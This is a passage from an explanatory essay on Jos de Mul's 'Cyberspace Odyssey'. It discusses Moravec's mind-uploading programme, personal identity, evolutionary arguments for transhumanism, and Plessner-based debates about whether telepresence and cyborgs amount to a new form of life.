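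De Mul thinks Moravec's work sometimes reads like an orgy of fantasies about control, and he recognizes in it the old religious hope for immortality and godlike powers. He still thinks dismissing the transhumanists would be unwise.

### The mind as a pattern

The whole programme depends on Moravec's premise that a person's identity lies in the structure and processes of the brain, whatever material carries them. He calls this "pattern-identity" and dismisses the rest as "mere jelly." He argues that a person cannot be the atoms of their body, because the body replaces all of them over a lifetime while the person stays the same.

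Moravec's biology is slightly off. In 2005 Swedish researchers dated human cells using traces of carbon-14 from nuclear tests, and found that the DNA in neurons of the cortex is about as old as the person, so its carbon atoms stay for life. This does little damage to his argument, since a person's identity probably doesn't depend on those atoms. The larger problem is that he has only shown that people survive a change of atoms when a living body replaces them a few at a time. It doesn't follow that the pattern alone is enough, in any material and after any interruption.

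Suppose engineers copy Anna's pattern into two robots. If having the pattern makes a robot Anna, both robots are Anna. Two things identical to a third are identical to each other, so the robots would have to be one person, but they clearly are not if one is in Paris and the other on Mars. Moravec accepts that copies would soon have experiences of their own and gradually become different people. He therefore needs another rule to decide which of them, if either, Anna became.

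His surgery avoids the problem because the surgeon destroys each layer of tissue as the simulation takes over, but his backups do not. Suppose Anna backs herself up on Monday and her robot body burns on Thursday. The copy that engineers start on Friday remembers nothing after Monday, which looks like mild amnesia. But they could have started it on Wednesday, while Anna was still alive. The existence of someone else with her memories would hardly have made her calmer about the fire.

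The philosopher Derek Parfit thought Anna had reason to. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argued that what matters in survival is that someone carries on a person's memories, character and plans, whether or not that someone is the same person. Two people can do that as well as one. On this view the backup is still worth having, but Anna gets a successor who remembers being her, which is less than Moravec promised. Žalec makes a similar distinction in *The Plausibility of Mind Uploading*. Uploading is supposed to preserve a person's memories and personality, but only on "optimistic" predictions does it also preserve her identity and make her immortal.

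The simulation might also feel nothing. Simulating Anna's mind in the robot produces a mind if minds are like Chalmers's virtual calculator, which really calculates, but only a model of a mind if they are like the virtual cup. Moravec's button cannot settle this, because the simulated layer sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, so the patient would report no difference either way.

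Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, questions the philosophical assumptions behind such hopes of "digital immortality". Gasser, in *Leibliche Existenz und die Vision des Mind-Uploading*, objects more specifically that believers in uploading have too narrow an idea of the mind and underrate its dependence on a living body. De Mul has reason to agree, since he argues elsewhere in *Cyberspace Odyssey* that experience remains bodily.

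### A tendency in evolution

De Mul admits that the pattern theory may be partly or wholly false, and that the forecasts may be as exaggerated as those of AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s. He still takes the transhumanists seriously, partly because much of their technology, such as pacemakers, artificial joints and insulin pumps, already existed when he wrote. He overstates one example, the successful "cryogenic suspension" of baboons. In the 1990s researchers cooled baboons to just above freezing and revived them, which is very different from reviving an animal after years in liquid nitrogen.

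His more ambitious reason is that the programme expresses a tendency in human culture that seems to rest on the evolution of life. Transhumanists took an interest in this argument. G.P. (2002) announced the article on a mailing list in *3 new articles on Transhumanity* and quoted De Mul's plan to show, from evolution and technology, that their scenario is "not without plausibility".

Chapter 13 has a section on the World Wide Web as a "superbrain". De Mul's 2017 essay on Wikipedia, *Encyclopedias, hive minds and global brains*, describes a tendency of this kind in detail. He relies on the neuropsychologist Merlin Donald, who divided the evolution of human thinking into stages. *Homo erectus* could communicate by imitation, for example by acting out an animal's movements. *Homo sapiens* added language, which lets people make unlimited sentences from a limited stock of words. Writing then moved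 memory outside the body, where many people could use it.

De Mul adds a stage for computers, which take over part of the thinking as well as the remembering. He argues that individual minds have become more closely connected over this history, while computers have moved closer to the body, from the mainframe to the smartphone. He thought that with implants, people appeared to be "at the edge" of a hive mind, in which the group does the thinking, as in a colony of bees.

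Francis Heylighen, whose Brussels research group De Mul's article links to transhumanism, had already proposed a design for making the web work like a brain. *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain* (Heylighen and Bollen, 1996) treats the web as an associative memory that can learn. If many readers go from a page about coughing to one about asthma, the system strengthens that link, much as connections between neurons grow stronger with use. A software agent looking for an answer starts from several relevant pages and spreads "activation" from them along the links. The pages that receive the most activation are the most likely answers.

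Search engines and recommendation systems now do something similar, and De Mul counts Amazon's book suggestions as an early sign of a "swarm mind". But these systems collect records of what people did without joining one person's thoughts to another's, so their success is weak evidence that minds are merging.

A tendency makes an outcome likely only if its causes continue. In Moravec's own figures, the average lifespan rose fourfold because fewer people died young, while the maximum hardly changed because nobody had found a way to stop ageing. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the average might have expected people to live to 200.

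Biological evolution is an even weaker guide. In *Full House* (1996), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared it to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunk ends up in the gutter even if every step is random, because the wall stops him on the other side. Life likewise began near minimum complexity and could spread only towards greater complexity, so complex animals could appear without any drive towards them, while most organisms remained bacteria. If Gould is right, human evolution gives no particular reason to expect successors. De Mul's case is stronger for culture, because people deliberately copy what works and build on it.

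De Mul himself reports an obstacle to the hive mind. The bees in a hive are close relatives, and genetic similarity seems to be a condition for a group to become a superorganism. The biologist Joan Strassmann, whom he quotes, thinks there is far too much conflict among human beings for that. Wikipedia's "edit wars", in which rival groups keep overwriting each other's text, support her view. De Mul hopes that a future Wikipedia would let users explore many competing lines of thought, but those users would still think as individuals.

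A tendency toward an outcome also does not make that outcome good. In Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More defines transhumanism as seeking to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life, guided by "life-promoting principles and values". He therefore needs a reason for those values besides the direction of evolution. De Mul's history shows why, since he mentions the hypothesis that language helped *Homo sapiens* drive other human species to extinction, and he connects writing with states and religions that controlled their members more tightly. He ends chapter 14 with "Uncomfortable Questions for Humanists", and one such question is what happens to those who do not join the next stage or are not needed in it.

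### The forecast for 2050

De Mul cites *Beyond Humanity* (1996), in which Gregory Paul and Earl Cox predicted that a substantial part of the transhumanist programme could be realised in the first half of this century if science kept up its pace. About halfway through that period, the forecast looks best for artificial intelligence. In 2001, De Mul's example of AI was chess programs. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

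Uploading is much further off. Biologists mapped the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In 2024 an international team published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and other researchers used it to build a simplified simulation that correctly predicted which neurons help the fly to feed. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Such mapping also destroys the brain, as Moravec's surgery would. To map a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, researchers cut the dead tissue into more than 25,000 slices. Their map, published in 2025, shows which cells connect, but making a working copy would also require knowing how strongly each connection acts and how the brain's chemistry changes it.

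Brain implants have advanced further than uploading. In 2024 researchers in California reported that a man who had largely lost his speech could put words on a screen with about 97 per cent accuracy, using 256 electrodes implanted in his brain. The implant helps him greatly, but the electrodes pick up only a tiny share of his brain's activity and don't give anyone else access to his thoughts.

If AI surpasses people long before anyone can upload a mind, humanity's successors will be machines that people built and trained, while people themselves remain in their bodies. Moravec expected intelligent robots as well as mind uploading, and he called the robots children. But the transhumanists' claim to fulfil the humanist ideal then becomes hard to defend, because a child's success is not the parents' own self-realization, however proud of it they may be.

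### De Mul on AI since the book

In December 2014, after Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might take over, De Mul discussed such predictions on Dutch television. REINS's *Dutch National TV* (2014) reports that he thought people had reason to worry about their growing dependence on machines even without a doomsday. REINS agreed, adding that handing over responsibility is already dangerous with machines far less intelligent than people. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed this danger. The tax office used a risk-scoring algorithm to help choose which parents to check, and wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

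De Mul was less successful as a forecaster. In an interview with Erasmus University Rotterdam from about 2018, he said that robots would not surpass human intellect for a long time. His reasons were that they had trouble climbing stairs and recognizing faces, and that nobody had managed to simulate even a roundworm's nervous system. But software had already matched people on a standard test of face recognition. The failure to simulate a roundworm is a good argument against expecting mind uploading soon, but it has little bearing on AI, because engineers built today's systems without copying any animal's brain.

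De Mul expected any superintelligence to combine human and artificial intelligence. He thought a swarm mind might help with problems as complex as the environment, but he objected to the way Google and Facebook used it to make money. *A post human scenario*, Studium Generale Eindhoven's announcement of one of his lectures, describes the prospect of everyone's brain in one network as "Unlimited and oppressive".

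In the interview he also said that people may be unable to stop the supermind but may be able to influence it, for example by making Google pay users for their data. De Mul's 2010 foreword likewise combines inevitability with choice, which is consistent if the direction is fixed and only the terms are open. But his evidence for a tendency does not show that the direction is fixed, because a cultural tendency is made up of choices. Cloning, which he listed in 2001 among the technologies that had become real, is a counterexample. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, yet many countries forbid cloning people, and there is no confirmed case of it.

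AI is a harder test than cloning because far more money and power depend on it. Even so, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They would have had little reason to sign if they thought no one could control the speed of that development.

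## Whether cyborgs are a new form of life

In Moravec's scenario, many uploaded minds eventually give up physical bodies. De Mul responds to this hope in chapter 11 of *Cyberspace Odyssey*, "Virtual Anthropology: Helmuth Plessner for Cyborgs". In an earlier version of the chapter, published as an article in 2003, he argues that people who enter cyberspace keep their bodies and in a sense acquire additional ones. He also came to think that having several bodies may take people beyond the human form of life. His critics have mostly attacked this idea rather than the claim that people in cyberspace remain bodily beings.

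Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline introduced the word "cyborg" in a 1960 article on space travel. They proposed altering astronauts' bodies so they could survive in space without spacesuits. People now use the word for many combinations of a living thing and a machine, such as a patient with a pacemaker. De Mul is more interested in people who see and act through robots and avatars, which stay outside the body.

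### Plessner's levels of life

Helmuth Plessner (1892–1985) was a German philosopher who had also trained as a zoologist. His main work, *Levels of Organic Life and the Human*, came out in German in 1928 and in English in 2019. Plessner wanted an account of life that did not start from Descartes's division of human beings into a material body and an immaterial mind, so he started from the boundaries of living things.

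A living thing has a boundary that belongs to it and that it must maintain, whereas a stone's outline is just where the stone stops. A bacterium, for example, has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out much else, and it dies if the membrane fails. Plessner calls the way a living thing relates to its boundary its "positionality", and he uses this to distinguish plants, animals and human beings.

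A plant regulates what crosses its boundary but, unlike an animal, has no centre from which to experience anything. Elize de Mul (2023), in *Digitale dubbelgangers* ("Digital Doubles"), describes her cat stretching a paw towards the fire and snatching it back when he feels the heat. A woman who burns her hand pulls it back in the same way, but she can also examine the hand as a doctor would, or feel foolish because her guests were watching. In Plessner's terms, she is her body, lives in it, and also *has* it. He calls this "eccentric positionality", because she lives from a centre and also stands at a distance from it. This distance is a relation that her living body has to itself, not a second place where she could stand.

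This distance is why Plessner calls human beings "artificial by nature". In his view, people know that they are living, so they have to decide how to live, and they need tools and customs to give their lives a form. He thought this need came from eccentricity itself, whereas Arnold Gehlen, another German philosopher, explained technology by what the human body lacks, such as fur and reliable instincts. If Gehlen was right, humans who had these could do without clothes and laws. Kockelkoren (2019), in *De techniek van de goede verstaander*, explains eccentricity as being an outsider to oneself. Such an outsider never feels entirely at home in what he has made, because he can step back from that too, a condition Plessner calls "constitutive homelessness".

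### Plato in a headset

De Mul uses Plessner to argue against the belief that cyberspace lets people leave the body. This belief is much older than computers. Plato taught that the mind can know perfect, unchanging forms and that the body gets in its way. In *The Metaphysics of Virtual Reality*, Heim wrote that "only a short philosophical step" separates this idea of knowledge from the contents of cyberspace. A virtual cup consists of exact geometry, with no cracks or tea stains, so it is a little like one of Plato's forms. Heim also had reservations about cyberspace. Van Brakel (1999), in *Telematic Life Forms*, quotes his remark about Plato and draws on his book for the worry that people who never meet face to face may lose their moral sense of each other.

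De Mul objects that the Platonic picture describes the experience badly. The user of a headset sees a virtual room from a certain height and direction. She sees it with her own eyes and may feel sick if the image lags behind her head movements. An avatar, or at least a viewpoint, gives her a place in the room. Dolezal (2009) similarly argues that the old model of a bodiless self that steers its body like a machine cannot adequately describe what surgeons experience when they operate through robots.

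This is a good argument against bodiless experience but a weaker one against Moravec, because an uploaded mind in a robot would also see and act from somewhere. Plessner himself wrote that being human "is not tied to a certain shape", only to an organization around a centre. To exclude the robot, De Mul would have to show that a machine cannot maintain its own boundary, which is what Plessner means by being alive. Today's robots do not maintain theirs, since a technician has to repair their casings, but the argument does not show that no machine ever could.

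De Mul also doubts that cyberspace could give its admirers what they want. According to *Virtual Anthropology*, a student's summary of the chapter, he thinks they hope for attributes once reserved for God, such as omnipresence. He warns of "omniabsence" instead, because someone who can be present in many places may not feel at home in any of them. Virtual reality would then deepen the homelessness that Plessner described.

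### An operator and her robot

Telepresence means perceiving and acting in a distant place through a remotely controlled device. In *Staying Here, Being There*, Pinotti (2022) discusses it as "bilocation", or acting here and there at the same time.

Suppose an engineer in a control room inspects a damaged reactor through a robot. Her headset shows the view from the robot's two cameras, her earphones play sound from its microphones, and its arms copy her arm movements. A pipe she sees on her left is to the robot's left. Her sight and hearing are centred in the reactor, between the cameras. Yet she still smells the coffee in the control room, feels her chair and senses the position of her own limbs. De Mul concludes that her centre of experience has doubled rather than moved.

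He thinks her eccentricity changes too. If the robot rolls into the control room and she turns its head towards her body, she sees herself wearing the headset. Normally her distance from her own body is only a relation to herself, which De Mul calls "virtual" eccentricity. Now she looks at her body from another physical place, which he calls "real" eccentricity. A person who has several centres and can stand back from each of them has "poly-eccentric positionality". A mirror or a security camera can also show someone her own body from outside, but the robot lets her act from the other place too, for example by tapping herself on the shoulder.

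If a beam falls on the robot, the engineer will probably flinch, because she sees it coming at her. If it crushes an arm, she feels no pain but can no longer pick anything up. If it smashes the cameras and microphones, the distant centre is gone, and she is sitting in her chair, shaken but unhurt. If she faints, however, nobody sees anything through the robot, even if it still works perfectly. The centre in the reactor therefore depends on the one in the chair, but not the other way round, so she does not have two centres in the sense in which the cat has one.

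Elize de Mul prefers to say that the robot extends the operator's lived body. Surgeons who work with robotic arms practise for a long time before the arm feels like part of their own body. They may feel displaced at first, but they find a centre again, and she sees no need for a new kind of positionality. She makes the same point about the Mars rover, which Jos de Mul repeatedly uses as an example. The rover is a poor example for either of them, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so the rover's drivers send a plan and wait for the results. By contrast, when surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001, the delay was about 155 milliseconds, short enough for them to respond to what they saw as they worked.

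Lindemann and Schünemann (2020), in *Presence in Digital Spaces*, also use only Plessner's existing concepts. Plessner held that people's contact with the world is always both direct and mediated, because they are aware of how things reach them. He called this "mediated immediacy". On this view, a grandmother on a video call can feel that she is with her grandson while knowing that she is looking at a screen. Her experience requires a medium, as all human experience does, but it does not require her to have a second centre.

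### What experiments have found

Psychologists can test part of De Mul's claim, because they can make people feel that an artificial body is their own. Aymerich-Franch (2020), in *Towards a Common Framework for Mediated Embodiment*, defines this effect as the illusion of *replacing* one's body with an avatar's, and argues that the framework should include robots. If "replacing" is the right word, the engineer has exchanged one centre for another, whereas De Mul's claim requires the engineer to have both at once.

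The flinch, at least, has experimental support. In 2013 Maryam Alimardani, Shuichi Nishio and Hiroshi Ishiguro asked 40 volunteers to control a pair of lifelike robot hands by imagining that they were grasping something. A computer detected this intention from their brain signals. In one condition the hands moved when it did so correctly, and in the other they stayed still. The researchers then stuck a syringe into one of the robot's hands. If the hands had been moving, the volunteers sweated more and reported more strongly that the hands felt like their own. Nobody had touched their real hands, so seeing and controlling the robot's hands was enough to make damage to the robot feel like a threat.

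In *Duplication of the Bodily Self* (2020), Arvid Guterstam and colleagues in Stockholm came closer to testing De Mul's doubling. Participants wearing headsets looked down at two artificial bodies lying side by side, while an experimenter touched both of these and the participant's real body at the same time. In three experiments, participants felt to some degree that both artificial bodies were theirs. In a fourth, the researchers put the two bodies in different surroundings and expected participants to feel that they were in two places, but did not find this effect. A fifth experiment, in which the viewpoint kept changing, gave only preliminary support for it.

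The fourth experiment suggests that people settle on one location more readily than De Mul assumes. This is a problem for him, because his engineer is supposed to have centres in two places. It does not refute him, however, because both bodies in the experiment were artificial and neither could act, whereas the engineer controls her robot and keeps the smells and sensations of her own body.

Sameer Kishore and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Destination Beaming*, let people act through two robots and a virtual body, all in different places. Participants reported some sense of owning and controlling these bodies, but they inhabited only one at a time and switched between them while software operated the others. This looks more like one centre moving very fast between bodies than three centres.

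Further experiments of this kind could settle whether people can feel that they are in two places at once, but they could not show that such people are a new form of life. This is because a participant who reports having two bodies is standing back from her experience and describing it, which Plessner thought human beings could always do.

### Objections from Plessner's readers

In *Machina sapiens*, Block (2019) argues that De Mul fails to ground a new level of life, and that Plessner's framework leaves no room for one. She bases this on "double aspectivity", Plessner's idea that a living thing has both an inside and an outside because its boundary faces both ways.

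Each of Plessner's levels adds a new relation. The animal has a centre from which it relates to its body and surroundings, and the human being also relates to that centre. A second centre would not create a new level, because it repeats what the animal already has. Adding another relation on top of the human one would not create a new level either. A man who is ashamed of his temper can also be ashamed of being ashamed, but this repeats something eccentric beings can already do. Plessner therefore held that a "further rise" was impossible.

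In *Not Terminated*, the sociologist Dierk Spreen (2014) thinks that people with machines in their bodies remain human. He places bodies on a scale from low-tech to high-tech. A person becomes a cyborg when technology crosses the skin, and can sometimes stop being one, for example when a doctor removes an implanted chip. An implant changes from something the person has into something she partly is, although it still needs power and repairs. Spreen cites estimates that 10 to 50 per cent of people in the Western world are cyborgs, so they are already common by his definition.

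He then considers an implant that reads a paralysed patient's brain signals and turns them into actions. If the software makes a mistake, it is unclear who has acted. Spreen answers that people have always lost control of their bodies. Plessner wrote about laughing and crying, in which the body takes over, and this loss of control doesn't make anyone less human. Unlike a software error, tears respond to the person's situation, so a tremor would be a better comparison, and it supports the same conclusion.

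Spreen rejects poly-eccentricity in a footnote, arguing that seeing the world from a position other than one's own is already an essential part of eccentric positionality. De Mul could reply that the engineer doesn't just imagine another position but sees and acts from it. This is a real difference in what people can do, but it does not show that they relate to themselves in a new way.

Peter-Paul Verbeek (2014), in *Plessner and Technology*, is more sympathetic to revising Plessner. He thinks poly-eccentricity accounts for virtual worlds but not for drugs and implants that change the mind. His example is a Dutch patient with severe Parkinson's disease, whom doctors treated with electrodes that stimulated areas deep in the brain. The patient's symptoms improved greatly, but he became uninhibited, had affairs and spent all his money, without noticing that he had changed. When the stimulation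 was off, he understood what had happened but was bedridden. He finally chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on.

Verbeek calls the position from which the patient made this choice "meta-eccentricity", because the patient had to decide how to relate to himself from then on, as well as what to do. Yet Verbeek denies that this makes him posthuman, because people have always shaped how they see themselves, for example through upbringing and religion, and brain implants make this explicit. Elize de Mul goes further, arguing that the stimulation changed what the patient experienced but left the structure of eccentricity intact. While it was on, he seems to have been *less* able to stand back from himself, so it does not seem to have raised him to a higher level.

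### De Mul's second version

De Mul (2014) restated his position in *Philosophical Anthropology 2.0*, his chapter in the volume he edited, which also includes Spreen's and Verbeek's chapters. He concedes that humans find it hard to avoid putting themselves at the centre, but he wants to remove the idea of a fixed human essence from Plessner's theory. He argues that eccentricity is itself a product of evolution and technology. Life has kept changing for some four billion years, so it seems naive to him to declare one species the highest possible stage. He holds that only experience of future life forms could decide the matter.

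De Mul then reverses Plessner's three laws. The first holds that human beings are artificial by nature, but de Mul expects future life to be "natural by artifice", because engineers will design living things. Mediated immediacy becomes "immediate mediality", in which people no longer notice the technology that makes an experience possible. Under Plessner's last law, the "utopian standpoint", people keep looking for a final home they cannot reach. De Mul replaces it with a "tragic standpoint", since humanity may be the first species to create its own successors, partly by choice and partly because it cannot stop remaking itself.

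One of de Mul's examples was DNA with six letters instead of four, which he expected biologists to create. In 2014 Floyd Romesberg's group in California reported a bacterium that could copy DNA with two additional letters. This bacterium is certainly natural by artifice. But it maintains its membrane and takes in food like other bacteria, so in Plessner's terms the extra letters, like a second viewpoint, do not create a new level of life.

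The 2014 essay is a good reply to Plessner's claim that nothing could ever surpass eccentricity, but a weaker one to Block, who wrote later. If experience is to decide whether a new level has appeared, someone must know what would count as one, and De Mul loosens the criterion without replacing it. When he writes that telepresence already involves people in creating "next-level life forms", he assumes the point in dispute. He also suggests that artificial life may one day interpret the world in ways beyond human understanding. If so, people might find it very hard to tell a higher form of life from one that was merely strange to them.

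### More centres or a new relation

The disagreement is about what defines a level of life. De Mul's argument is plausible, at least for the future, if the number of centres is enough, but telepresence does not qualify if a level requires a new way of relating to oneself. Plessner's own distinctions favour the stricter test. Nobody puts the octopus on a different level of life from the cat, even though most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which can do a good deal without instructions from the brain.

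De Mul found a better example in a 2019 essay that Elize de Mul discusses. Some twins joined at the head share part of the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Such a twin may feel pain from her sister's tooth and be wrong about whose toothache it is. De Mul imagines an artificial thalamus that would connect other people this way. It would affect their relation to themselves, because they could be wrong about whose experience they were having. The engineer, by contrast, never doubts that she is the one looking through the robot. Elize de Mul finds the case more convincing than telepresence, though extremely rare. But the twins are two human beings with an unusual connection. If sharing a thalamus does not make them a new form of life, sharing an artificial one would not be enough to make other people a new form of life.
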